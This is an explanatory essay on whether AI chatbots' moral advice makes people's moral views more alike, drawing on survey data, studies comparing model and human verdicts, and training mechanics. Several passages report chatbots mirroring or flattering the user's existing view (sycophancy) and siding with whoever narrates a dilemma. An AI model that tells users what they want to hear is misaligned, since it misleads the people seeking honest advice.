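# AI moral advice and the diversity of moral views

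## What is moral diversity, and how could an AI system reduce it?

Moral diversity is the range of moral views that people in a population hold. Take the question "May I move my father into a care home against his wishes?" Some people would say that children have no right to overrule a grown man's decision about where he lives. Others would allow the move once care at home has become dangerous or has exhausted the person providing it. Many people now put such personal questions to AI chatbots like ChatGPT, which run on language models (software that learns from very large amounts of text to produce replies in ordinary language). A few companies make the chatbots that most people use, so the chatbots' advice may be making users' moral views more alike. Homogenisation is the term for such a fall in diversity across people, whether or not any one person's view gets better or worse.

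### How people differ over the care-home question

The World Values Survey (2023), an international programme that puts the same questions to people in many countries, asks whether children have a duty to take care of an ill parent. In China in 2018, 62% of respondents agreed strongly, 36% agreed and about 1% disagreed. Taiwan shares much of China's Confucian background, but a year later only 21% of respondents there agreed strongly, while 53% agreed and nearly 13% disagreed (World Values Survey, 2024). Respondents in Chile in 2018 were even more divided, with 24% agreeing strongly, 41% agreeing, 18% taking neither side and about 16% disagreeing. These figures are not weighted to match each country's population, but the gaps are too wide for weighting to explain.

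Europe contains a similar range. In European and World Values Survey data, agreement that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents ranged from 93% in Georgia to 16% in the Netherlands. The figures come from a Twitter user's map of the data, which the Institute for Family Studies, a US think tank, reproduced.

A duty to provide care does not settle what to do when the father refuses to move. Research on family carers addresses that question more directly. *A Review of Ethnicity, Culture, and Acculturation Among Asian Caregivers* contrasts two approaches to filial piety, the Confucian duty of respect and care towards parents. In the family-centred approach, adult children sacrifice their own needs, while the other approach is individualistic, which the review regards as characteristic of Western cultures. This contrast is useful but oversimplified. In the United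 States, Pew Research Center's *Family responsibilities* found that majorities assign adult children a great deal or a fair amount of responsibility for elderly parents who need care. Relatives who share a tradition also disagree about what it requires. *The experiences of East Asian dementia caregivers in filial culture* reports that most carers considered nursing home placement unfilial, that relatives criticised those who chose it, and that the decision often damaged family relations.

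What people do sometimes differs from what everyone involved would have said beforehand. *Deciding upon Transition to Residential Care for Persons Living with Dementia* draws on interviews with Iranian families in Sweden who had moved a relative into residential care. All the carers said they were too tired to go on. They also knew that their relative did not want to leave, so they kept the relative out of the decision, which the researchers describe as loving deception.

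### What exactly is diverse

Discussions of moral diversity often confuse disagreement, value pluralism and tolerance, although none of them entails the others. Disagreement is a fact about people that a survey can measure. Value pluralism is the philosophical theory that there are several basic values, which cannot all be reduced to one. On this theory, the father's freedom and his safety might both matter, with no common scale for weighing them. Tolerance is a policy towards people whose views one does not share. A daughter may know that her brothers disagree with her and think they are mistaken. A philosopher may accept value pluralism in a village where everybody strikes the same balance between freedom and safety. Someone who believes that the care-home question has exactly one right answer may still want the law to leave families alone.

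Homogenisation refers only to the loss of disagreement. A chatbot could explain to every user that freedom and safety are both real values, recommend respect for people who weigh them differently, and still leave all its users with the same opinion about the father.

Diversity of verdicts is also different from diversity of reasons. Suppose two sisters both refuse to move their father, one because she thinks the choice is his and the other because she thinks she should be the one to care for him. A count of verdicts would show that they agree. But if their father develops severe dementia and cannot choose for himself, the first sister's reason no longer applies while the second's still does, so they may come to disagree about moving him.

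*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examined people's moral verdicts and their reasons separately. It used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly, along with 51,776 human judgements, each with a verdict (acceptable or unacceptable) and a written rationale. The researchers sorted the values in the rationales into 60 groups. People's reasons varied widely, and the ten most common values made up only 35.2% of all mentions. Reddit users do not represent humanity as a whole, so the full range is probably wider. Language models drew on a narrower set of values than the Reddit users did.

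Advice can change a person's moral verdict without giving them reasons for it. This happens in moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because an adviser holds it, without grasping the reasons behind it. If a son adopts a chatbot's verdict this way, he belongs to a group when we sort people by their verdicts, but to no group when we sort them by their reasons.

Diversity can also be measured within groups or between them, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose everyone in one country thinks that a father must stay with his children, and everyone in another thinks that he may decide for himself. There is no diversity within either country, but there is a good deal across the two together. Suppose both populations then consult the same chatbot, and each ends up evenly divided. A researcher who studied only one country would report that diversity had increased,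 while one who compared national averages would report that it had collapsed, because the difference between the countries had vanished.

### Counting views

Suppose 100 people answer the care-home question. Fifty hold that the father's choice is final as long as he is able to make it. Thirty would allow the move if his home has become unsafe, and twenty believe that children must do the caring themselves. The number of views is three, but it would still be three if 98 people held the first view and one held each of the others.

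The effective number of views takes the size of each camp into account. It starts from Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses how uncertain one would be about the view of a person picked at random:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Here p₁ is the share of people who hold the first view, p₂ is the share who hold the second, and so on. The natural logarithm is written ln. The effective number is the exponential of the entropy, D = e^H. If everyone agrees, D is 1, and if people are split equally among three views, D is 3.

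For the 50/30/20 split, the three terms are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, which add up to an entropy of 1.03 and give a D of 2.8. If fifteen people from each of the smaller camps join the largest one, the split becomes 80/15/5, entropy falls to 0.613 and D falls to about 1.85. All three views still have adherents, but the group is a little less diverse than one split evenly between two views.

The same formula can be applied to real surveys. If each of the five possible answers to the World Values Survey item counts as a separate view, the effective number of views is about 2.1 for the Chinese sample, 3.4 for the Taiwanese and 4.0 for the Chilean. These figures depend on how one draws the categories, and merging "agree strongly" with "agree" lowers the Chinese figure to 1.1. The formula also does not measure how far apart views are, so two mild variants of one opinion count as much as two irreconcilable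 ones. A fall in D does not show whether the change was for the worse, because that depends on whether moral diversity is worth having.

### Four links

For AI advice to homogenise moral views, four things have to hold together:

1. The answers are alike. Output diversity, the spread of answers that AI systems give to the same question, has to be low.
2. Many people receive them.
3. Users move towards them. The influence weight is the fraction of the distance towards the AI's answer that a user moves after hearing it.
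4. The movement lasts, and other influences do not offset it.

The process stops if any step fails. Some chatbots tend to repeat the user's existing view, which researchers call mirroring or sycophancy. A chatbot that always did this would give people no common answer to converge on. A uniform answer changes little if hardly anyone reads it or if readers ignore it. A son whom the chatbot has persuaded may still return to his earlier view after talking to his sister that evening.

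The effects multiply, so one weak link can make the overall change small. In the 50/30/20 split, suppose that half of each camp consults a chatbot that always sides with the largest camp. If every user from the two smaller camps adopted its view, the split would become 75/15/10 and the effective number would fall from 2.8 to 2.1. If only one in five of them did, the split would be 55/27/18 and the effective number would be 2.7, a change that most surveys would miss. The result also depends on which camp the chatbot favours. If it sided with the smallest camp and won over one in five of its users from the other two, the split would become 45/27/28 and the effective number would rise to 2.9. A uniform answer can thus make a population more diverse for a while if it favours a view that few people held.

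Experiments on the third and fourth links have had mixed results. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification (2025)* found that the chatbot's advice influenced users' judgements, whereas *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations (2026)* found that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when their choices had real stakes. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values (2026)* reports that the effects on users' values persisted. No published study appears to have followed the spread of moral views in a population of AI users over time, so any conclusion about the whole chain is an inference from studies of its parts.

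### How many people ask, and whom they ask

Individual advisers have long reached many readers. A London newspaper printed what may have been the first advice column in 1691, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. But a columnist answers only a few letters a week, and most readers have to apply the replies to their own lives, while a chatbot replies to each person about his or her own situation.

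The scale is also different. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in July 2025, around 10% of the world's adults. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (29 September 2026) cites 1.2 billion weekly users. That is the company's own count, and it includes people who want help with tasks such as spreadsheets, not only advice.

Independent surveys suggest more modest use. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that about half never used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily. One in ten turned to chatbots for emotional support, as did one in five adults under 30 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so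 some people who never open a chatbot still read AI-written answers.

It is harder to establish how much of this use concerns personal or moral questions. Chatterji and colleagues classified a large sample of ChatGPT messages from 2024 and 2025 and found that 1.9% dealt with relationships and personal reflection. Users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so roughly 50 million a day would have been on these subjects. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from March and April 2026 and found that people were asking what they should do in their personal lives in about 6% of them. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the first counts messages by topic and the second counts whole conversations by what the user wanted.

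Anthropic sorted these conversations into nine domains, one of which was ethics. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of the conversations, and ethics and four other domains made up the rest. These figures understate the moral content because Anthropic classified each conversation by its most prominent topic. A question about moving one's father into a care home could easily have been counted under health or relationships. In some of the real AI conversations studied in *Who's in Charge? (2026)*, users repeatedly asked whether their spending, dating or career choices were acceptable, though few would have said they were asking about ethics. They often adopted the AI's moral language as their own.

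People who use chatbots often may also ask them for advice often. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons (2026)*, 45% of 121 participants asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% never did. But 87% of the participants used chatbots for some purpose at least a few times a week, far above the rate among US adults, so the result is weak evidence about the general public.

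We cannot tell from these figures whom people would have asked otherwise. Anthropic found that 22% of people mentioned having sought other support, such as from family, friends or professionals, and acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Whom a chatbot replaces matters because it removes a source of variety if people would otherwise have asked a hundred different friends and relatives, but may add some if a whole village would otherwise have consulted the same priest.

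The number of AI advisers also matters, and the assumption that a single system advises everybody needs testing. OpenAI claimed, when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, that it drew six times the monthly web visits of the next largest AI app. But rivals also have a substantial following. According to Pew figures listed by The Next Web (2026), 44% of US adults had used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 14% Meta AI, with Grok, Claude and Character.ai below 10% each. These shares add up to 116%, while only 49% of adults use any chatbot, so the average user has tried more than two. CTV News also reported that OpenAI reached a billion users later than it had first expected, amid growing competition.

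Competition maintains output diversity only if the rival systems answer differently. If ChatGPT and Gemini give a worried daughter the same advice about her father, consulting both exposes her to no more views than consulting one.

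## Do AI systems give everyone the same moral answers?

When most people agree on a moral question, AI systems usually give the majority's answer. When people are divided, a system tends to favor one side, and rival systems often favor the same side for the same few reasons. But a small change in wording can reverse the answer, so two users with the same problem may still get different advice.

### Verdicts on divided questions

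The most direct evidence comes from the Reddit dilemmas that Russo and colleagues collected, starting with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Language models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text, so a model might repeat what commenters had written. Models also tend to favor whoever is telling the story. To address both problems, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, retell each post in neutral terms. They then asked it three times whether the new version still looked like a post from the original forum, and kept only the 7.2% of dilemmas that it never flagged.

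They put each remaining dilemma to ten models, asking each model as many times as there were human judgements. They then measured the gap between the share of people who found the conduct acceptable and the share of the model's answers that did. Suppose 60% of commenters thought a son was right to move his father into a care home, and a model approved in 85% of its answers. The gap would be 25 percentage points, about the average for the three OpenAI models tested (GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku had average gaps of 29 to 33 points. The gaps for Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, Qwen 1.5 72B and DBRX Instruct were about as large or slightly larger.

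These averages combine easy and hard cases, where the results differ greatly. The models matched people well when more than 90% of commenters agreed. When commenters split almost evenly, the gap for the OpenAI models grew to about 34 points. On a dilemma that divides people exactly in half, a gap of that size means the model gives one verdict 84% of the time and the other 16%. The effective number of verdicts is then about 1.55, compared with 2 among the people. In an earlier version of the paper, Russo and colleagues report that the dominant verdict was usually "acceptable".

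The researchers also pooled all the models' answers into what they call a council. This reduced the average gap only to 22 points, and left it at about 30 points on the most divided dilemmas. If half the models had leaned towards approval and half towards disapproval, pooling would have largely cancelled out their errors. The models must therefore have leaned the same way much of the time, which suggests that a user gains little variety by consulting several of them.

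The ten models did not include Google's Gemini, but a political study described in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) did. The study used a candidate quiz from the 2022 Danish general election to examine several widely used models, including those behind ChatGPT. All the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked how to vote. Party preferences are only loosely related to views about a father's care, though, so this is weak evidence about moral advice.

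Russo and colleagues tested ten models, all from early 2025 or before. The models' makers have since released newer ones, for which the exact gaps may be different.

The neutral retelling also removed the models' bias towards the narrator. On the original posts, the models matched commenters well when more than 90% of them backed the narrator, but much less well when more than 90% condemned the narrator. After the retelling, the models did about equally well in both cases. People who ask a chatbot about their own conduct usually tell the story from their own side, so everyday answers probably favour the user more than these tests suggest. This bias works against homogenisation, because a brother and sister who disagree about their father could each describe the quarrel and each receive approval.

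### A short list of reasons

The models' explanations were narrower than their verdicts. Ten values made up 81.6% of all the values that the models mentioned, against 35.2% for people's top ten. Nine of the ten values were the same on both lists. The models had therefore picked up what people most often care about, but they returned to it far more often than people do:

| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
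|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |

People raised some values that the models neglected, including inclusivity, convenience, communication and child welfare. Some of these matter in family life even if they sound too humble for moral philosophy. A daughter might reasonably say that the care home is ten minutes from her house, or that nobody has yet asked her father what frightens him about it. A model that focuses on autonomy and well-being would tend to leave these considerations out.

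Russo and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the values that came up in each dilemma, scaled so that 1 means every value had an equal share. People averaged 0.57 and the models 0.46, and the difference was largest on the dilemmas that divided people most.

To sort the values, the researchers used a language model to extract 3,783 different expressions from the explanations, grouped them by similarity of meaning, and had five annotators revise the groups. Four of the five arrived at the same 60 values. The process is reasonably careful, but the human and model explanations are not fully comparable. The human explanations are forum comments by many different people, while the researchers told the models to act as an "impartial moral evaluator" and explain themselves concisely. That instruction probably encourages abstract words such as "autonomy", so some of the difference may be stylistic.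 A chatbot that discusses a problem with a user over several messages might also bring up more values.

### Countries and languages

A narrow set of answers affects some populations more than others. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison between people and models, surveyed 15,000 people using nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The work came mostly from researchers at Meta, which makes the Llama models.

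The survey used 60 everyday requests to a chatbot, each with four replies for participants to choose from. Most sets of replies varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual autonomy ("self-expression"). For example, if someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, one reply might mention the strength that faith brings, and another might say only that healing takes time.

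People's preferences clustered around the balanced replies, but in every country a substantial share of participants fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. The researchers had 21 open and commercial models answer the same requests freely, 20 times each. In English, almost all the models' average scores fell into one combination, secular and self-expressive. That range covered only 41% of people's scores. Even when a model produced four replies to a request, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional reply and only 30% contained one that emphasised security.

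Two features of the design exaggerate the contrast. People's scores came from model-generated replies that the researchers had curated to express different values, whereas the models' scores came from their own unrestricted replies. Each participant also saw only 20 of the requests, while each model answered all of them, so chance spreads people's scores out more than the models'. Neither feature explains why all 21 models lean in the same direction. A more serious limitation is that a preference for a certain kind of reply is not the same as a moral view, and some of the requests were about matters such as writing and travel rather than personal troubles. The study first appeared in July 2025, so its 21 models probably date from the first half of that year or earlier.

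The models' replies varied somewhat with the language of the request. In French, Italian and Portuguese, they still leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and security-minded values. A Hindi speaker and an English speaker may therefore receive somewhat different advice from the same system. This preserves some diversity between language communities, but it doesn't preserve disagreement among Hindi speakers, or the differing views of the many Indians who write to chatbots in English.

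A model may also fail to reproduce a culture's moral views even when asked to. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave six models a standard 36-item questionnaire on moral intuitions about matters such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The models were a small and a large version each of Llama (United States), Mistral (France) and Qwen (China). He told each model which of 19 cultural contexts to answer from, collected 50 sets of answers from each model for each culture, and compared them with answers from people.

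People's answers differed most across countries on authority, loyalty and purity. Llama 3.1 8B barely distinguished between cultures on authority and loyalty, and its answers stayed close to the average. Mistral 7B's answers were far from people's for every culture. On 34 of the 36 items, its answers were statistically indistinguishable across cultures, whether it was answering as a Japanese, Nigerian, Belgian or other respondent. Larger models did not consistently match people's answers better. The large Mistral model came much closer than the small one, but the small Qwen model came closer than the large one.

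Münker concludes that language models homogenise moral diversity, but his results are more mixed. Qwen 2.5 7B gave significantly different answers for different cultures on 34 of the 36 items, and it was also the closest to the human answers overall. Llama 3.1 8B distinguished between cultures on 21 items. The reported distance between the large Llama model's imitation of Japanese respondents and the human answers is 4.335, although the ends of the answer scale are only 4 points apart. The reported distances therefore cannot be simple averages of the gaps on individual questions, and they are safer as a ranking of models than as a measure of how wrong each one was. Münker used only openly available models that researchers with modest computers can run, and left out those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so his results are weak evidence about the chatbots most people use.

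Models can also get differences within a country wrong. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) found that models overstated how concerned the less concerned groups of Americans are about climate change and understated the concern of the more concerned groups. The models also assumed that men and women differ in the same way in every ethnic group, which was accurate for White and Hispanic Americans but not for Black Americans.

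### Why training narrows answers

Three stages in the making of a reply can each reduce its variety.

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, so views that appear often in that text become more likely in its output. Münker suspects that Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies are over-represented in the text. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of models' environmental attitudes, describes another concern, that models trained mainly on historical data reproduce established narratives. Advice about cars may be an example. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reports on a study in which, in almost every region, chatbots recommended electric vehicles less often than people there were buying them. The researchers suggest that the training data may lag behind changing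 norms.

The second stage is preference training, in which developers adjust the model towards answers that human or AI raters prefer. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a reply that defends the father's right to refuse, and 40% prefer one that puts his safety first. A common method gives each reply a score, and sets the difference between the two scores to match the raters' split:

score(refuse) − score(safety) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

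The scores keep no record of the fact that there were two camps. They show only that one reply is somewhat better than the other. Training then makes the higher-scoring reply more likely, while a penalty stops the model from moving too far from its starting point. If the model began by giving both replies equally often, the best it can do under these rules is

P(refuse) / P(safety) = e^(0.41 / β)

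where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 1, the model defends the father's refusal 60% of the time, which reproduces the raters' split. When β is 0.1, a common setting in research, it does so about 98% of the time. A modest majority among the raters has become near-unanimity in the answers, although no rater changed their mind and nobody intended the result. Real training involves many replies and imperfect optimisation, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how any particular chatbot behaves.

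Raters can also choose only from the replies they are shown, and a model has usually written those. Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering someone an apple or a banana when they want a mamey, a tropical fruit. If none of the replies to a grieving user mentions faith, the data will contain no sign that some raters would have preferred one that did.

The researchers tested how much this matters by trying to train two Llama models towards each of the four kinds of value in turn. They used requests from PRISM, a collection of human preferences designed to be diverse, and an AI judge picked whichever available reply better fitted the target value. With the original replies, which came from 21 different models, the trained versions hardly differed from the untrained ones. The researchers then replaced these replies with sets written by a single model that had been told to represent diverse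 values. The judge now preferred the trained models' replies about 70 to 90% of the time. Asking one model to vary its answers had therefore increased diversity more than adding more models.

The third stage comes when the chatbot writes its reply. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a setting called temperature determines how strongly it favors the most likely ones. Each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T), where T is the temperature. In a simplified case, one word determines the answer to the care-home question, and the model's probabilities match the 50/30/20 split among the population. At a temperature of 1, its answers follow the same split. At 0.5, the shares become roughly 66%, 24% and 10%, and the effective number of views falls from 2.8 to 2.3. At 0, everyone receives the most likely answer.

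The data only partly support this. When Russo and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and human verdicts rose from 25 points to 34. But Zhang and colleagues found no steady relationship between temperature and the range of values in the replies. A higher temperature changes the wording, but the new wording may express the same value. For example, a chatbot can give two daughters the same advice by telling one to "honour his wishes" and the other to "respect his independence".

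Of the three stages, the first seems the easiest to compensate for, because the narrowness is mainly in the models' default behaviour. Models can express traditional and security-minded values when asked to. In Zhang and colleagues' test, an instruction to represent diverse values, which named neither kind, raised the proportion of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%, and the proportion with a reply that emphasised security from 30% to 53%.

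### Dynamic Moral Profiling

Russo and colleagues used this hidden range to bring models' verdicts closer to people's. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, gives a model a different set of moral priorities each time it answers. It works as follows:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in people's explanations across all the dilemmas. Call the resulting shares G₀.
2. For each topic, such as family or money, draw a set of shares Gₜ from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions that add up to 1. In symbols, Gₜ ~ Dirichlet(αG₀). The number α controls how closely each topic keeps to the overall pattern.
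3. For every answer needed, sample a profile from the topic's shares, for instance three values with a weight for each.
4. Tell the model to judge the dilemma by that profile and to explain its verdict.

One answer about the father might then rest mainly on family, stability and safety, and the next on freedom, honesty and comfort. The profile does not specify a verdict, so the model could in principle give its usual verdict and change only the values it uses to justify it.

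The average gap between the models' verdicts and people's fell from 22 percentage points for the council to 8, which the researchers report as a 64.3% improvement. On the most divided dilemmas it fell from 31 points to 5. Value diversity, measured by entropy, rose by 13.1%, from 0.46 to 0.52, and the ten most common values accounted for 51.3% of mentions, down from 81.6%. The detailed list of values seems to have mattered, because the models did no better than before when the researchers built profiles from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, a well-known framework in psychology.

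The headline figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the profiles came from people's comments on the same dilemmas used for testing. The result also depends on α. The gap was 8 points when α was 10, but 18 when it was 1 and 14 when it was 50. A better guide is a test on 300 further dilemmas, where the gap fell from 24 points to 11, a reduction of 54.2%. Entropy rose only from 0.47 to 0.50, compared with 0.55 for people. These dilemmas came from the same English-language forum, so the test does not show that the method would work for family disputes in Chile or Taiwan.

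Dynamic Moral Profiling makes a collection of answers more diverse, but a user normally sees only one. The daughter whose answer is based on the profile with family and stability in it would have received a different verdict a minute later, and she has no way of knowing this. The researchers therefore tried a variant that combines several profiles into one explanation covering a range of reasonable perspectives. They showed 100 people pairs of explanations, one standard and one combined. On a seven-point scale, the combined explanations scored 4.46 for reflecting several perspectives and the standard ones 4.11. Participants preferred the combined version in 51.6% of comparisons, so users apparently don't mind a wider range of views but don't strongly prefer it.

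### Narrow reasons and unstable verdicts

The studies described so far mostly repeat a question in the same words. The results are very different when the wording changes. Oh and Demberg have shown that relabelling the options in a moral dilemma can change a model's verdict, even though the label has no bearing on what anyone ought to do.

Other effects of wording are more systematic. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models' moral judgements with people's in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, even when action might help more people. They also leaned towards answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse the recommendation. For example, a model could answer "no" to both "Should I move my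 father?" and "Should I leave my father where he is?" Wording also influenced the human participants, but they did not show this pattern.

News reports in October 2026 described a similar preference for existing policies. They covered *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a paper in Environmental Research Communications by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo in Canada. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives the fullest account of the method. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios in which lower emissions conflicted with animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each version once as a new proposal and once as a policy already in force, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots.

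In one pair of scenarios, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already the rule and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

On average, the chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when a plan already existed and about 34% when it was new, so the recommendation was about twice as likely for an existing plan. Anthropocene Magazine wrote that it was 7.5 times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The two averages give an odds ratio of about 4.5, and the larger number presumably comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between scenarios and chatbots. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

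ScholarPeer reports no strong sign of the bias in recipes or advice on home heating. For cars, the chatbots were about four times as likely to suggest an electric vehicle to a user whose previous car had been electric, though the researchers call this result tentative. The chatbots might have been favouring the status quo, but they might equally have been mirroring the user.

A chatbot's answers can also change over time. The political scientist Aengus Bridgman told a Canadian parliamentary committee that during Quebec's 2026 election campaign, ChatGPT recommended a political party one day and declined to recommend one the next, according to Global News' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear*. Even with such a change, voters who ask on the same day may all get the same answer.

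A model can hold a narrow set of values and still give erratic verdicts, because each verdict depends on the balance between those values. Suppose a model gives the father's autonomy a weight of 1.0 and his safety a weight of 0.9, so it sides with autonomy by a margin of 0.1. If some feature of the wording adds 0.2 to safety's weight, the verdict flips, but the model's explanation still mentions only autonomy and safety. On a question where the margin is 2.0, the same change of wording makes no difference. We should therefore expect the least stable verdicts on closely balanced questions, which will often be the ones that divide people. A model can give one verdict 84% of the time when a divided dilemma is repeated in identical words, because repetition doesn't change the balance, and still be easy to turn around by rewording the question.

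AI systems' moral advice varies somewhat between users because it can change with the wording of a question. But this variation has little to do with what the users believe. Two sisters with the same convictions may get opposite advice because one asked about moving their father and the other asked about leaving him at home. If both accept the advice, they will disagree about what to do, even though they heard the same few reasons.

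The effects of wording also do not necessarily cancel out across chatbots. In the Waterloo study, differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in answers, so the preference for existing policies was largely common to all of them. If this preference extends to family decisions, which the study did not test, chatbots would tend to advise leaving a father at home if he lives there and keeping him in a care home if he has already moved. Families would then mostly be advised to keep their current arrangement, both in a country where most old people live with their children and in one where care homes are normal. The difference between the two countries would persist, but people in each who were considering something unusual would receive less encouragement.

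## Do language models make people's writing and ideas more alike?

Uniform answers reduce diversity among people only if people adopt them. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in creative work, where they can compare what people write with and without a language model's help. People who take ideas from a model usually produce better work, but their work is also more alike. The increase in similarity shrinks or disappears when people supply the ideas themselves or when the model's suggestions are varied, and one large experiment found the opposite.

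### The story experiment

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote unaided, a second could request one three-sentence story idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Of those who could request an idea, 88.4% did. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had had help.

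The ideas improved the stories. Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Usefulness ratings, which covered how well a story suited its audience and how likely a publisher would be to develop it, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. Most of the benefit went to less creative writers. Everyone had first taken a standard creativity test, listing ten words as different from one another as possible. Among low scorers, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and brought their stories level with those of high scorers, who gained almost nothing.

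To measure how alike the stories were, Doshi and Hauser turned each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. For two embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists when treated as arrows. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average embedding of the other stories in its group and multiplied the result by 100. Unaided stories scored about 90. Access to one idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72.

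Doshi and Hauser describe these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of the unaided stories' scores, which was only 8.1 points. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) presents the same percentages as increases in similarity itself, which rose by less than 1%. That figure understates the effect, because short stories on the same topic all score close to 90. Judging from the published figures, access to one idea raised similarity by a little over half a standard deviation (a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average story in the one-idea group was closer to its group's norm than about 70% of unaided stories were to theirs.

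Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by accepting AI help, while readers as a group get a narrower range of stories. The writers had no obvious way of noticing this narrowing. They rated their own stories about the same with and without AI ideas, and a writer who sees only their own story cannot tell that it resembles someone else's.

### Six effect sizes

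Other experiments point the same way, but there are fewer of them than the size of the literature suggests. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. They expressed each result as Hedges' g:

g = J × (mean with AI − mean without AI) / pooled standard deviation

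J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the overestimation of effects in small studies. People who worked with AI produced more creative work than people who worked alone (g = 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (g = −0.863, 95% confidence interval −1.328 to −0.398). That interval covers anything from a modest reduction in diversity to a very large one.

The diversity estimate rests on only six effect sizes from four papers. Two come from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, presumably one for each group with access to AI, and both groups were compared with the same unaided group. Both effects are smaller than the pooled figure, so larger effects elsewhere must have raised it. One of the other papers appears to compare stories by people with stories by models, which does not show how a model's help affects people's writing. The direction of the pooled result is plausible, but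 its size could easily change as more studies appear.

### An experiment with the opposite result

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues found that AI ideas made people's ideas more diverse. Holzner and colleagues included this experiment in their analysis of originality but not in their analysis of diversity.

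The experiment had 844 participants from 48 countries, who suggested creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre, a shoe or a bottle. Before answering, they ranked a set of example ideas by creativity. In the control condition, the examples came from people who had recently done the same task, so each person's idea became an example for those who followed. In the other conditions, ChatGPT had written a few or many of the examples, which were sometimes labelled as AI-written. Each chain of participants restarted after 20 people, and there were 175 chains.

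Ideas were more diverse in the conditions with many AI examples. When those examples were labelled, the measured distance between ideas was larger than in the control condition in about two out of three random comparisons. The effect was slightly weaker without labels. Showing people only a few AI examples made little or no difference. The researchers wrote that AI made ideas "different, not better", since the ideas were no more creative on average.

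Changes within the chains help to explain this. In the control condition, ideas became more alike as each person borrowed from earlier participants. When people saw many AI examples, diversity held roughly steady. The AI examples seem to have brought in ideas from outside the group, which interrupted its drift towards a few favourites.

The conflict with Doshi and Hauser therefore depends a good deal on the comparison group. Their unaided writers worked alone and never saw one another's stories, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues' control participants were already influencing one another. The same AI suggestion can narrow the range of ideas among people who would otherwise have thought independently and widen it among people who would otherwise have copied one another.

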